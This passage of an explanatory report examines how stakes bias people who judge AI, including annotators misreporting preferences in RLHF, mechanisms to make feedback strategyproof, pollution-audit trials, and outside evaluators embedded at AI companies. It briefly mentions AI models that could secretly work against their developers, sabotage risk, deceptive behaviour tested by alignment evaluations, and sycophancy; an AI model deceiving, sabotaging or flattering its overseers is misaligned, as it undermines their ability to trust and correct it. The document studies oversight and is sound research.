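Length may be one of those cues. In *JudgmentBench*, annotators picked the higher-quality work more often than chance, and about two thirds of that advantage was associated with length. Annotators may have used length as a substitute for reading, or better work may have tended to be longer. Annotators do not all prefer long answers, as the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 show.

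Raters also approve of answers whose faults are hard to see. *GAUGE* (2026) checked customer-service conversations against an objective test of whether the AI had completed the task. The AI had failed in 23 of the 40 conversations that a human panel rated as satisfying. But AI judges, which do not get tired or hurry to finish, made similar errors, so laziness is unlikely to be the main explanation. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), participants rated how confident they would be in following advice and how difficult it would be to follow. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and answers with flaws.

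None of these studies tests whether raters favor answers that are easy to check, and apparently no other published experiment does either. Researchers could test this by paying some annotators by the hour and others by the comparison, then having both groups choose between two equally correct answers, one laid out to be quicker to check. If annotators paid by the comparison chose that answer more often than those paid by the hour, they would probably be doing so to save effort. A developer might still welcome some of this preference, because answers that are easy to check also help users.

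Reducing an annotator's influence over the model would do little to remove the incentive to save effort, because the annotator benefits as soon as they choose.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of how a stake in the AI's behavior affects ratings would randomly assign raters a payoff from that behavior, show everyone the same pairs of outputs, and include a disinterested group. No published experiment appears to have done this in ordinary preference labeling. Each of the earlier experiments lacks at least one of these parts. For example, the dictators had money at stake in every choice, and nobody in the die-roll experiments chose training data for a flat fee.

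The used-car advertisements could serve as the task. Participants would help to train an assistant, which would then write a new advertisement in a simulated market with real payments. All of them would receive the same fee for rating, and none would earn anything directly from choosing A or B. The instructions would ask which advertisement is best for everyone it affects. Chance would place each person in one of four groups:

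| Group | Extra payment after training |
|---|---|
| Sellers | More if the assistant's advertisement raises the sale price |
| Buyers | More if the advertisement helps them avoid overpaying |
| Disinterested raters | A fixed amount equal to the average for sellers and buyers |
| Late learners | The same as sellers or buyers, but they learn which only after rating |

The gap between sellers' and disinterested raters' ratings would measure how far a seller's stake moves ratings, and the buyers' ratings would show whether the opposite stake moves them equally. Late learners' ratings would show whether hiding people's positions brings their ratings back to the disinterested level. Some comparisons should be unrelated to the sale, because a difference between groups on those would suggest that the payments had changed how carefully people worked. Repeating a few comparisons would show how much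 people disagree with themselves.

Researchers could also pay participants to predict which advertisement most of the disinterested raters chose. If sellers predicted this correctly but still rated in their own favor, they would know that their ratings differed from the majority's, which would suggest strategic misreporting. If their predictions were skewed in the same direction as their ratings, sincere bias would be more likely.

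The experiment does not need to be large. Suppose a stake raises the share of raters who choose to hide the fault from 40% to 50%, the rough estimate from the lawsuit experiments. With one rating per person, researchers would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person made 20 comparisons, and ratings by the same person were correlated at 0.1, fewer than 60 people per group would be enough.

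Studies should also vary how much each participant's ratings influence the assistant. Some participants could train an assistant alone, while others contribute 1% of the data. If having a stake changed ratings only among people training alone, the bias would be less worrying for large datasets, but it would still matter for assistants that learn from a single user.

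## Raters who misreport to steer the trained model

Suppose a developer asks three raters how far an AI system should lean toward its user in a dispute, on a scale from 0 (strictly neutral) to 1 (always on the user's side). They want 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. If they answer honestly and the developer averages their answers, the setting is 0.43. The rater who wants 0.8 can raise it to 0.5 by reporting 1. If the developer uses the median (the middle answer), the setting is 0.3 whether that rater reports 0.8 or 1.

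Under the median, none of the three can gain by lying. The raters who want 0.2 and 0.8 could change the setting only by reporting a value on the other side of 0.3, which would move the setting further from their ideal. The rater who wants 0.3 already has the ideal setting. The median is therefore strategyproof here, provided that people like a setting less the further it is from their ideal.

Averaging the reports gives every rater a reason to exaggerate. Once the rater who wants 0.8 reports 1, the other two do best by reporting 0, and the average ends up at 0.33. The developer sees two zeros and a one and can learn little from them about what the raters wanted. These raters know their reports are false, unlike the litigants in the lawsuit experiments, who mostly seemed to believe their own predictions.

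*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) compared voting by average and by median in a laboratory. Groups of five divided a budget among three public projects. Each person was assigned an ideal division and did better the closer the result came to it. Under the average, people voted for extremes, at least when the best exaggeration was easy to work out. Under a version of the median, honest votes were more common but still rarer than theory suggests. People whose vote could not change the result often gave a false one, since it made no difference to how well they did. Groups still did better overall under the median.

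### How comparisons reward misreporting

Raters in RLHF compare outputs instead of reporting a number, but they can exaggerate too. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that a fully flexible reward model based on the Bradley–Terry formula, given unlimited comparisons, ranks outputs by their Borda score. This score, which comes from a voting rule, is the chance that a random rater prefers an output to a randomly drawn alternative. A rater can therefore help a favorite by voting against its strongest rival, even in comparisons that do not include the favorite.

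For example, five raters, two of them sellers, compare three used-car advertisements in every possible pair. One advertisement discloses a gearbox fault, one hides it, and one is mostly gibberish. The sellers prefer the advertisement that hides the fault and the other three raters prefer the one that discloses it, but all five think the gibberish is worst. The sellers then pretend to prefer the gibberish to the advertisement that discloses the fault.

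| Advertisement | Votes won, all honest | Votes won, sellers misreport |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses the fault | 8 | 6 |
| Hides the fault | 7 | 7 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 2 |

The advertisement that hides the fault now ranks first, although three of the five raters still vote for the one that discloses it when they compare the two directly. If the model started out equally likely to write any of the three advertisements and λ were 0.1, it would hide the fault about 95% of the time instead of 2%. Test questions with known answers would catch a rater who prefers gibberish, but the sellers could use a dull advertisement instead.

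*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists resistance to this kind of strategic feedback among the unsolved problems of AI training.

### What one strategic rater can do

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) model the problem mathematically in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each of k raters judges n pairs of outputs. An output has known features, such as humor or length, and each rater's reward is a weighted sum of them. The developer wants the AI behavior with the highest average reward across raters, but has to learn each rater's weights from their comparisons. A strategic rater answers every comparison as if they had weights other than their true ones.

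One of their examples has two raters and two options, which could be advertisements. One rater cares only about how well an advertisement sells and the other only about how honest it is. A balanced advertisement scores 0.5 on both features, while a pushy one scores 0.75 for selling and 0 for honesty.

| Reward | Balanced | Pushy |
|---|---|---|
| Sales-minded rater, true | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Honesty-minded rater, true | 0.5 | 0 |
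| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Sales-minded rater, pretending to dislike honesty | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the misreport | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The sales-minded rater pretends to dislike honesty, which cancels out the other rater's preference and gets the pushy advertisement. The researchers use examples like this to show that two published methods for handling disagreement among raters are not strategyproof. One maximizes average reward, and the other maximizes the reward of the worst-off rater.

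They also prove that a single strategic rater can ruin the result of the averaging method, however many honest raters there are. Suppose everyone else wants accuracy, and one rater slightly prefers slang. One output is accurate. Another has a trace of slang and a great many exclamation marks, which nobody cares about, so it is worth almost nothing to anyone. If the lone rater pretends to love exclamation marks as much as all the others together love accuracy, the developer trains the model to produce the second output.

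This worst case requires one rater to appear to care as much as all the others combined. This can happen when a developer estimates each rater's weights separately, because very consistent choices look like strong preferences. In ordinary pooled data, a rater who supplies 1% of the comparisons can shift any percentage calculated from the data by at most one percentage point.

### The price of a strategyproof method

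Making a method fully strategyproof can also reduce the reward it achieves. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any such method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward (a tenth with ten raters), even with unlimited data.

The proof turns the choice of an AI output into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. According to this theorem, if voters can rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rules that do not involve chance are dictatorships, which always choose one voter's favorite. Suppose one of ten raters is the dictator. The dictator's favorite output is worth 1 to them and nothing to the other nine raters, while another output is worth 0.99 to the dictator and 1 to each of the others. The dictatorship chooses the first output, which has a total value of 1, over the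 second, which has a total value of 9.99. A developer could avoid a dictatorship by always choosing between the same two outputs, but both might be worthless to everyone.

Picking the dictator at random does not solve the problem. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favorite that is worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and a compromise is worth 0.99 to each of them. A random dictator always chooses their own favorite, for a total value of 1, even though the compromise would give a total of 9.9.

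A developer can avoid these extreme cases if raters' preferences have enough structure. The theorem assumes that raters can rank outcomes in any order, but in the opening example nobody whose ideal is 0.2 would prefer 0.8 to 0.3, which is why the median worked.

### Taking the median of raters' weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, that relies on this kind of structure. The developer computes a maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE) of each rater's weights, meaning the weights that best explain that rater's choices, along with a margin of error. The developer then takes the median weight for each feature. Because the margins of error leave a range of plausible medians, the developer chooses the AI behavior with the best worst-case result across that range.

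The method assumes that a model can combine any level of one feature with any level of another. The best model then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight, and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. A rater who likes humor therefore gains nothing by exaggerating that preference. If the median weight on humor is positive, the model is as humorous as it can be. If the median is negative, the rater's true weight is already above it, so reporting a higher weight does not change the median.

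In practice, features often conflict. An advertisement cannot be both as short and as thorough as possible, for example, and such conflicts can again give people a reason to lie. Puppe and Rollmann give an example in which five people divide a budget of 100 among three projects. The three medians total only 80, so the rule scales them up. One person who wants to spend 20, 20 and 60 can get exactly that by claiming to want 35, 35 and 30. Such lies are hard to find, though, and none of the participants who had a similar opportunity in the experiment managed to use it.

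Even with independent features, the method is only approximately strategyproof. Random error in a rater's choices can give a small positive weight the wrong sign, so exaggerating may help to make the sign clear. The possible gain is limited as follows, leaving out logarithmic terms:

gain from misreporting ≤ constant × κ × √(d / n)

Here d is the number of features, and κ is smaller when the rater's comparisons cover more of the ways the model might behave. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater would halve the limit.

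There is a similar limit on how far the trained model falls short of the best average reward:

shortfall ≤ constant × √(d / k) + constant × c × k × √(d / n)

The factor c is smaller when the comparisons cover the best behavior well. The first term comes from the difference between the median and the average, and it shrinks as more raters join. The second comes from estimation error and grows with the number of raters. If the number of raters doubles, each rater must provide about four times as many comparisons to keep this term constant.

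The first term depends on the median approaching the average in a large group. That is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not if they are lopsided. If 60% of raters mildly dislike a feature and 40% badly need it, the median will stay negative no matter how many raters the developer hires, even though the average is positive.

The paper contains proofs but no experiments. It assumes that rewards are simple weighted sums, which is a strong simplification for a language model. A developer would also need to know who made each comparison.

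### Charging raters for their influence

Charging raters for changing the result can also discourage misreporting. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers several groups, such as hospitals or departments of a company, that share one model. Each group reports its size and how much it values different outputs. The developer maximizes the groups' total value, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Sun and colleagues prove that, without charges, a group can usually gain by misreporting, for example by understating the value of its least favorite output to make that output rarer.

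They adapt a charge from auction theory, known as the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment:

charge = best total for the others without this group − total for the others with it

Both totals include the drift penalty, but the two advertisements above can illustrate the charge without it. If the sales-minded rater is honest, the model writes the balanced advertisement, as it would have without that rater, so the charge is zero and the rater keeps a reward of 0.5. If the rater lies, the model writes the pushy advertisement and the honesty-minded rater loses 0.5. The liar gets a reward of 0.75 but is charged that amount, leaving 0.25.

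Honest raters may also have to pay, because raters are charged for their influence whether or not they lied. Without the honesty-minded rater, the other rater would have received 0.75 instead of 0.5, so the honesty-minded rater owes 0.25.

Under this scheme, honesty is each group's best choice whatever the others report, but only if groups can put a monetary value on the model's behavior and care only about that value minus the charge. To calculate the charges exactly, the developer would have to train an extra model for each group, leaving that group out. Sun and colleagues suggest using saved versions from the main training run or stopping the extra runs early, although these shortcuts weaken the guarantees.

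They tested the scheme on Llama-2 7B, a small language model, using two simulated groups instead of human raters. In one test, one group valued harmlessness and the other valued humor. A group gained by overstating its size or its disagreement with the other group when there were no charges, but honesty gave the best result in every case they tried with charges.

Companies that buy a shared model might accept such charges, but annotators expect to be paid, and few users would pay to press a thumbs-up button. A vendor could perhaps deduct the charge from an annotator's bonus. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe payments as often impractical in real applications, and their method does not use them.

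### Paying for surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, pays people for honest opinions when nobody can check whether the opinions are right. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, set out how it works. Each person gives an answer and predicts how common every answer will be. The score is

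score = ln(actual share giving the same answer / predicted share) + prediction score

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose raters predict that 30% will choose the advertisement that hides the fault, but 40% do. That answer scores ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29. Raters predicted 70% for the other advertisement and 60% chose it, so that answer scores ln(0.6/0.7), or about −0.15. The less popular answer scores higher because it is more common than raters predicted.

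Raters do best by answering honestly because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who prefers to disclose the fault will usually give a higher estimate of how many people share that view than someone who disagrees with it. Each rater should therefore expect their own opinion to be the surprisingly common answer.

This reasoning requires people to start from the same background beliefs and to expect everyone else to answer honestly. The original version also needs a large group, though later researchers developed versions for small ones. The theory also assumes people want only to maximize their score, which is a bigger problem when raters have a stake in the model's behavior. If steering the model is worth $10 to a seller and an honest answer earns a few extra cents, the seller does better by lying.

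Mytsyk and colleagues used the score to train a language model instead of to pay people. They sampled several of the model's answers to the same true-or-false question, scored them as if they came from different respondents, and trained the model to earn higher scores. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure from a user 4% of the time, down from 23%. Nobody appears to have tried either payment scheme on people who rate AI outputs and have a stake in the result.

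### Honest ratings from people with a stake

Strategyproof rules do not affect a seller who sincerely sees no harm in hiding the fault, and neither payment scheme corrects that view. The truth serum rewards the seller for reporting it. Charges make the seller pay for harm to others whose preferences the developer has collected, but not for harm to buyers who never rate the advertisements.

Taking the median of raters' choices can even increase the effect of a stake that some of them share. Suppose five raters honestly choose how far the AI should lean toward its user. Those without a stake choose 0.3, and those with one choose 0.7.

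| Raters with a stake, out of five | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.7 |

The median protects disinterested raters completely while they are in the majority, but gives them no influence once they are not. It would suit a pool of annotators where a few people have something to gain, but would be a poor choice for feedback from users, who may nearly all gain from an assistant that takes their side.

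Halpern and colleagues note that many developers combine several labels for each comparison by majority vote before training, which has a similar effect. If 60% of a large pool of raters are sellers who choose to hide the fault and the rest choose to disclose it, a majority vote among five chosen at random would favor hiding it 68% of the time.

### Whether raters have enough influence or knowledge

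A rater in a large pool usually has little to gain by misreporting. Suppose raters are evenly split over the two used-car advertisements, and one seller makes 1% of the comparisons. If that seller switches all their choices to the advertisement that hides the fault, its pooled share rises from 50% to 51%. With λ at 0.1, the trained model hides the fault about 60% of the time instead of 50%. If hiding it every time would be worth $100 to the seller, the switch is worth about $10. A seller who makes one comparison in 10,000 would gain about 10 cents.

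Ten cents might still tempt someone who loses nothing by lying, but it is hardly worth working out how to lie. People can also feel less responsible when they have little influence, as the dictator game experiments suggested, though that would make them more selfish rather than more calculating. Coordinated groups are a greater risk. If 100 sellers each make one comparison in 10,000 and agree to vote the same way, together they have as much influence as the seller who makes 1% of the comparisons.

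Personal assistants give people much more influence, because a system that adapts to one user learns mainly from that user. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, found that ordinary people adjust their feedback to such systems. They built a music player and told half of their 750 participants to expect personal recommendations at the end. Those participants clicked "like" or "dislike" 3.6 more times on average than the others.

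The researchers also varied what they told participants about the algorithm. Those who heard that it relied more on likes and dislikes clicked them 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 among those who heard that it relied more on listening time. The songs came from the same random pool in every group, so the music cannot explain the difference. In a survey afterward, nearly half said that they tried to steer algorithms in daily life. Some said they ignored things they liked so that they wouldn't get too much of the same.

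Most of this behavior is not misreporting. Someone who clicks "like" more often on songs they enjoy is communicating their taste more clearly, and the algorithm may serve them better. Ignoring a song they enjoy is closer to a false report. The participants also wanted recommendations that suited them, and they had no reason to influence what the algorithm recommended to other people.

Raters probably know enough to exaggerate but not enough to use subtler strategies. Anyone can mark an answer that benefits them as "much better", but voting for gibberish to hurt a rival answer requires some idea of how the developer combines the votes, which raters rarely have. Puppe and Rollmann's participants likewise exaggerated when it was easy to see how, and missed more complicated opportunities. A developer may therefore prevent some misreporting by keeping secret how it combines votes, at least until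 raters can ask an AI system to work out a strategy for them.

Users are harder to manage than annotators because a developer can't choose them or easily pay them for honesty. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that research on rater incentives usually assumes contracted professionals, and proposes a check for users. The developer shows users answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the stronger model's answers. This should identify careless users, but a user could pass the check by choosing the better answer in most comparisons and misreporting only when they have a stake in the result.

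## Auditors and AI evaluators paid by those they judge

A company that pays for its own audit may prefer a favorable judgment, and an auditor who wants repeat business has reason to provide one. The payment schemes in the previous section assume instead that the payer wants an honest judgment.

The best field evidence comes from a randomized trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors of several hundred factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

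### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A 1996 court order required heavily polluting plants in Gujarat to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. The regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

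The researchers worked with the regulator to test a reform at 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half of the plants, chosen at random, came under new rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

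Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the usual arrangement, where auditors did not expect their readings to be checked. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the study's estimates.

| Arrangement | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements | Falsely reported as within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
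| Reformed | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform eliminated about 80% of the false reports. Under the usual arrangement, auditors tended to report figures just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. Only 7% of their readings exceeded the limit, compared with 59% of the repeat measurements.

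Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time. They reported fewer readings within the limit at the plants where the central fund paid them, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

Plants also polluted less once auditors reported more honestly. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reform. Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. These plants also had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under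 1.5 times the limit.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The researchers doubt that some of the other parts would work alone. Without repeat measurements, auditors could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately, and without random assignment, plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. The trial was also too short to show whether the colleges would eventually collude with auditors.

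An auditor who reports a reading without taking it knows that it may be false, whereas the forensic experts in the lawsuit section may have sincerely believed their scores. The trial is therefore strong evidence that changing incentives can reduce deliberate misreporting, but weaker evidence about sincere self-serving bias. Central payment might still reduce that bias by removing the reason to favor one side. Accuracy bonuses may do less, since paying the students who played lawyers for accurate predictions did not make them less biased.

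A developer could copy much of the reform for preference data by assigning comparisons at random, paying raters from a fund that the product team does not control, and having disinterested raters repeat a fifth of the ratings. The colleges in Gujarat measured a physical quantity with standard equipment, but repeat ratings are a less certain check because disinterested raters may know less about gearboxes than the sellers do.

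### What rotation can and cannot fix

Rater rotation means reassigning judges regularly so that they don't form lasting ties with the people they judge. The economist Klaus Abbink tested the idea in *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004). In his laboratory game, one player acted as a company and could offer money to another, who acted as an official. The official could keep the money and then decide whether to do the company a favor at other people's expense. Some pairs stayed together, while other players changed partners every round. When partners changed, companies paid less in bribes and officials made fewer harmful decisions.

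Officials in the game could take a bribe without returning the favor, so a company had to trust the official it bribed. Pairs who stayed together could build that trust over many rounds, but players who changed partners could not.

Financial auditors need time to learn a client's business, which is a drawback of rotating audit firms. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms periodically since the 1970s. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015), Mara Cameran and colleagues found that new audit firms in Italy worked more hours in their first year, but the quality of the audited earnings was lower in the first three years than later in the same firm's tenure. This evidence gives little support to frequent changes of firm, although it does not rule out that rotation prevents a few serious frauds.

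When Congress was preparing the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, three former chairmen of the US securities regulator testified in favor of mandatory rotation of audit firms, according to Duflo and colleagues. Congress instead chose a compromise that lets the firm stay but requires the partner who leads the audit to step aside after five years. This breaks the closest personal tie and keeps most of the expertise.

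Before the trial, Gujarat already had a rotation rule that barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet false reports were common. The trial did not test this rule, so false reports might have been more common without it. But a plant that had to change auditors could choose another lenient one, and the outgoing firm needed a new client, who would also value leniency.

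A hypothetical example shows the limits of rotating auditors. Suppose an auditor understates pollution by 4 points to win future business, plus 1 point for each year already spent with the same client. Over nine years with one client, the average understatement is 8 points. Changing auditors every three years reduces it to 5, and changing every year reduces it to 4. Rotation can't reduce it further, because every replacement also wants future business. A central fund that chose and paid the auditors could remove the remaining 4 points.

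The same applies to people who rate AI outputs. If car sellers choose the advertisement that hides the gearbox fault 60% of the time, hiring different sellers every week will leave the figure at 60%. Rotating annotators within one vendor also doesn't change their shared interest in keeping the client happy. Rotation is more useful when an evaluator would otherwise work with the same developer for months and get to know the staff.

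Evaluators of advanced AI also need time to learn a company's systems, so rotating them often could be as costly as rotating financial auditors. A company could follow the American compromise by changing the lead evaluator every few years and keeping the rest of the team. It could also have the old and new teams overlap for a few months.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure is an easier remedy, because the judge keeps the stake and only has to tell people about it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found that disclosure can backfire. They asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

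Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when their incentive was secret and about $24 when the researchers disclosed it. People who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so they earned less than people who did not know.

Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected people to discount what they said. They may also have felt freer to exaggerate once people had been warned. Both explanations could apply to an evaluator who discloses a financial tie in a footnote and then feels less need to guard against its influence.

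Disclosure can still help if it leads people to avoid conflicts. *Nothing to Declare* (Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict were more likely to refuse it when they would have to disclose it. The advisers in the coin experiment had no such choice and no professional reputation to protect.

### Evaluators working inside AI companies

In fall 2026, two leading AI companies began bringing outside evaluators into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

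OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behavior such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training.

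The table compares the terms for two of these teams.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Who can redact | Anthropic can require redaction of certain sensitive information | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
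| Who publishes | METR, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo Research, in two reports |

Apollo Research can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

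In both companies' programs, the company chose its own judges, as the plants did in Gujarat, but payment arrangements differ. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, but says that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has another stake because it partners with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude. METR has historically relied on donations and declined funding from AI companies, although it has used free computing credits from them.

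Goodfire's case shows that an evaluator can have a stake besides its fee. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's assessments, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. That could help improve models, but it is different from an independent audit.

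Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company for access. If a company can end the arrangement whenever it likes, an evaluator may hesitate to publish a harsh report for fear of not being allowed to do another. Working with several companies reduces this pressure, because losing one of them hurts the evaluator less than losing its only source of access. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

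### Reasons for embedding evaluators, and objections

Anthropic argues that it needs outside evaluators because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine this material and tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally.

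Evaluators have their own reasons for wanting to work inside companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late, because the model could already have caused harm while the company was using it internally. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to problems, which outsiders cannot judge from the model alone.

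Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, writes that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay can prevent others from exploiting a weakness, but it also gives the company time to prepare its response.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's program falls far short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Altman had pledged employee-level access, but the program gives each evaluator access for a defined task. Mowshowitz shares this criticism but welcomes the program, because nobody forced OpenAI to do it and the evaluators are credible.

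In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

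Rotation would at least partly address the social ties, but the field is small, and a replacement might well have friends at the same companies. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually make people wait before moving between an auditor and its client. Such rules are useful, but readers can't tell from METR's disclosure how far to discount its conclusions, and the coin experiment suggests that they may not discount them enough.

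### Conclusions without the evidence behind them

In Gujarat, the colleges could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same pollution again, but readers of an AI evaluation often cannot see the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it described the important redactions where it could.

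This is better than letting the company edit the conclusions, but readers have to trust METR. An evaluation's value depends more on the evaluator's independence when the company removes more of the evidence.

The same work shows how a company and an outside evaluator can read similar evidence differently. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

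METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but it thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had shared extensive non-public data with METR and could redact any of that data from the review, but METR still published the disagreement.

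The public wording resembles the Gujarat auditors' habit of reporting figures just below the limit, but a single estimate near a threshold proves little because an honest one can fall there too. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

### Employees who judge their employer's models

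AI companies still rely heavily on their own staff to judge their models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk was very low, but not negligible, that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic employees wrote the report, and two other employees reviewed it. METR reviewed it separately, and Anthropic published both reviews.

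Employees usually know their company's AI systems better than outside evaluators do, and they may notice problems that outsiders would miss. But their salaries, their friendships and any shares they own tie them to the company. People who join an AI company are also likely to think its work is worthwhile, so they may be inclined to see its models as safe even without pressure. Rotating evaluations among employees would not change this, because they all have much the same stake.

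An employee may also risk more than an outside evaluator by reaching an unwelcome conclusion. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, cites firings at OpenAI as evidence that letting companies police themselves is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, and the article is an opinion piece that argues for stronger safeguards. It does not measure how often fear changes a judgment.

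Even when staff judge honestly, the company can overrule them, as OpenAI did with the testers who had doubts about its sycophantic GPT-4o update. A separate review can inform people outside the company about such disagreements if the reviewers can see the staff's original judgments and publish their findings.

### What would show that an evaluation was biased

A conflict of interest is a reason to check a judgment, but not proof that the judgment is wrong. In the Gujarat trial, repeat measurements could show that judgments were wrong. The trial could also show that the audit arrangement was responsible, because the plants that kept it were chosen at random.

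Research on credit ratings comes close to this standard without an experiment. Duflo and colleagues describe a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. This suggests that the stake affected the ratings, because a general difference in method would not obviously grow with the amount of business.

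None of the AI evaluations described here provides comparable proof. They involve conflicts of interest and some disagreements between companies and evaluators, but they do not show what an evaluator without those ties would have concluded from the same evidence. METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which is evidence against the company dictating METR's findings. But METR might have been harsher still if it had not needed Anthropic's cooperation.

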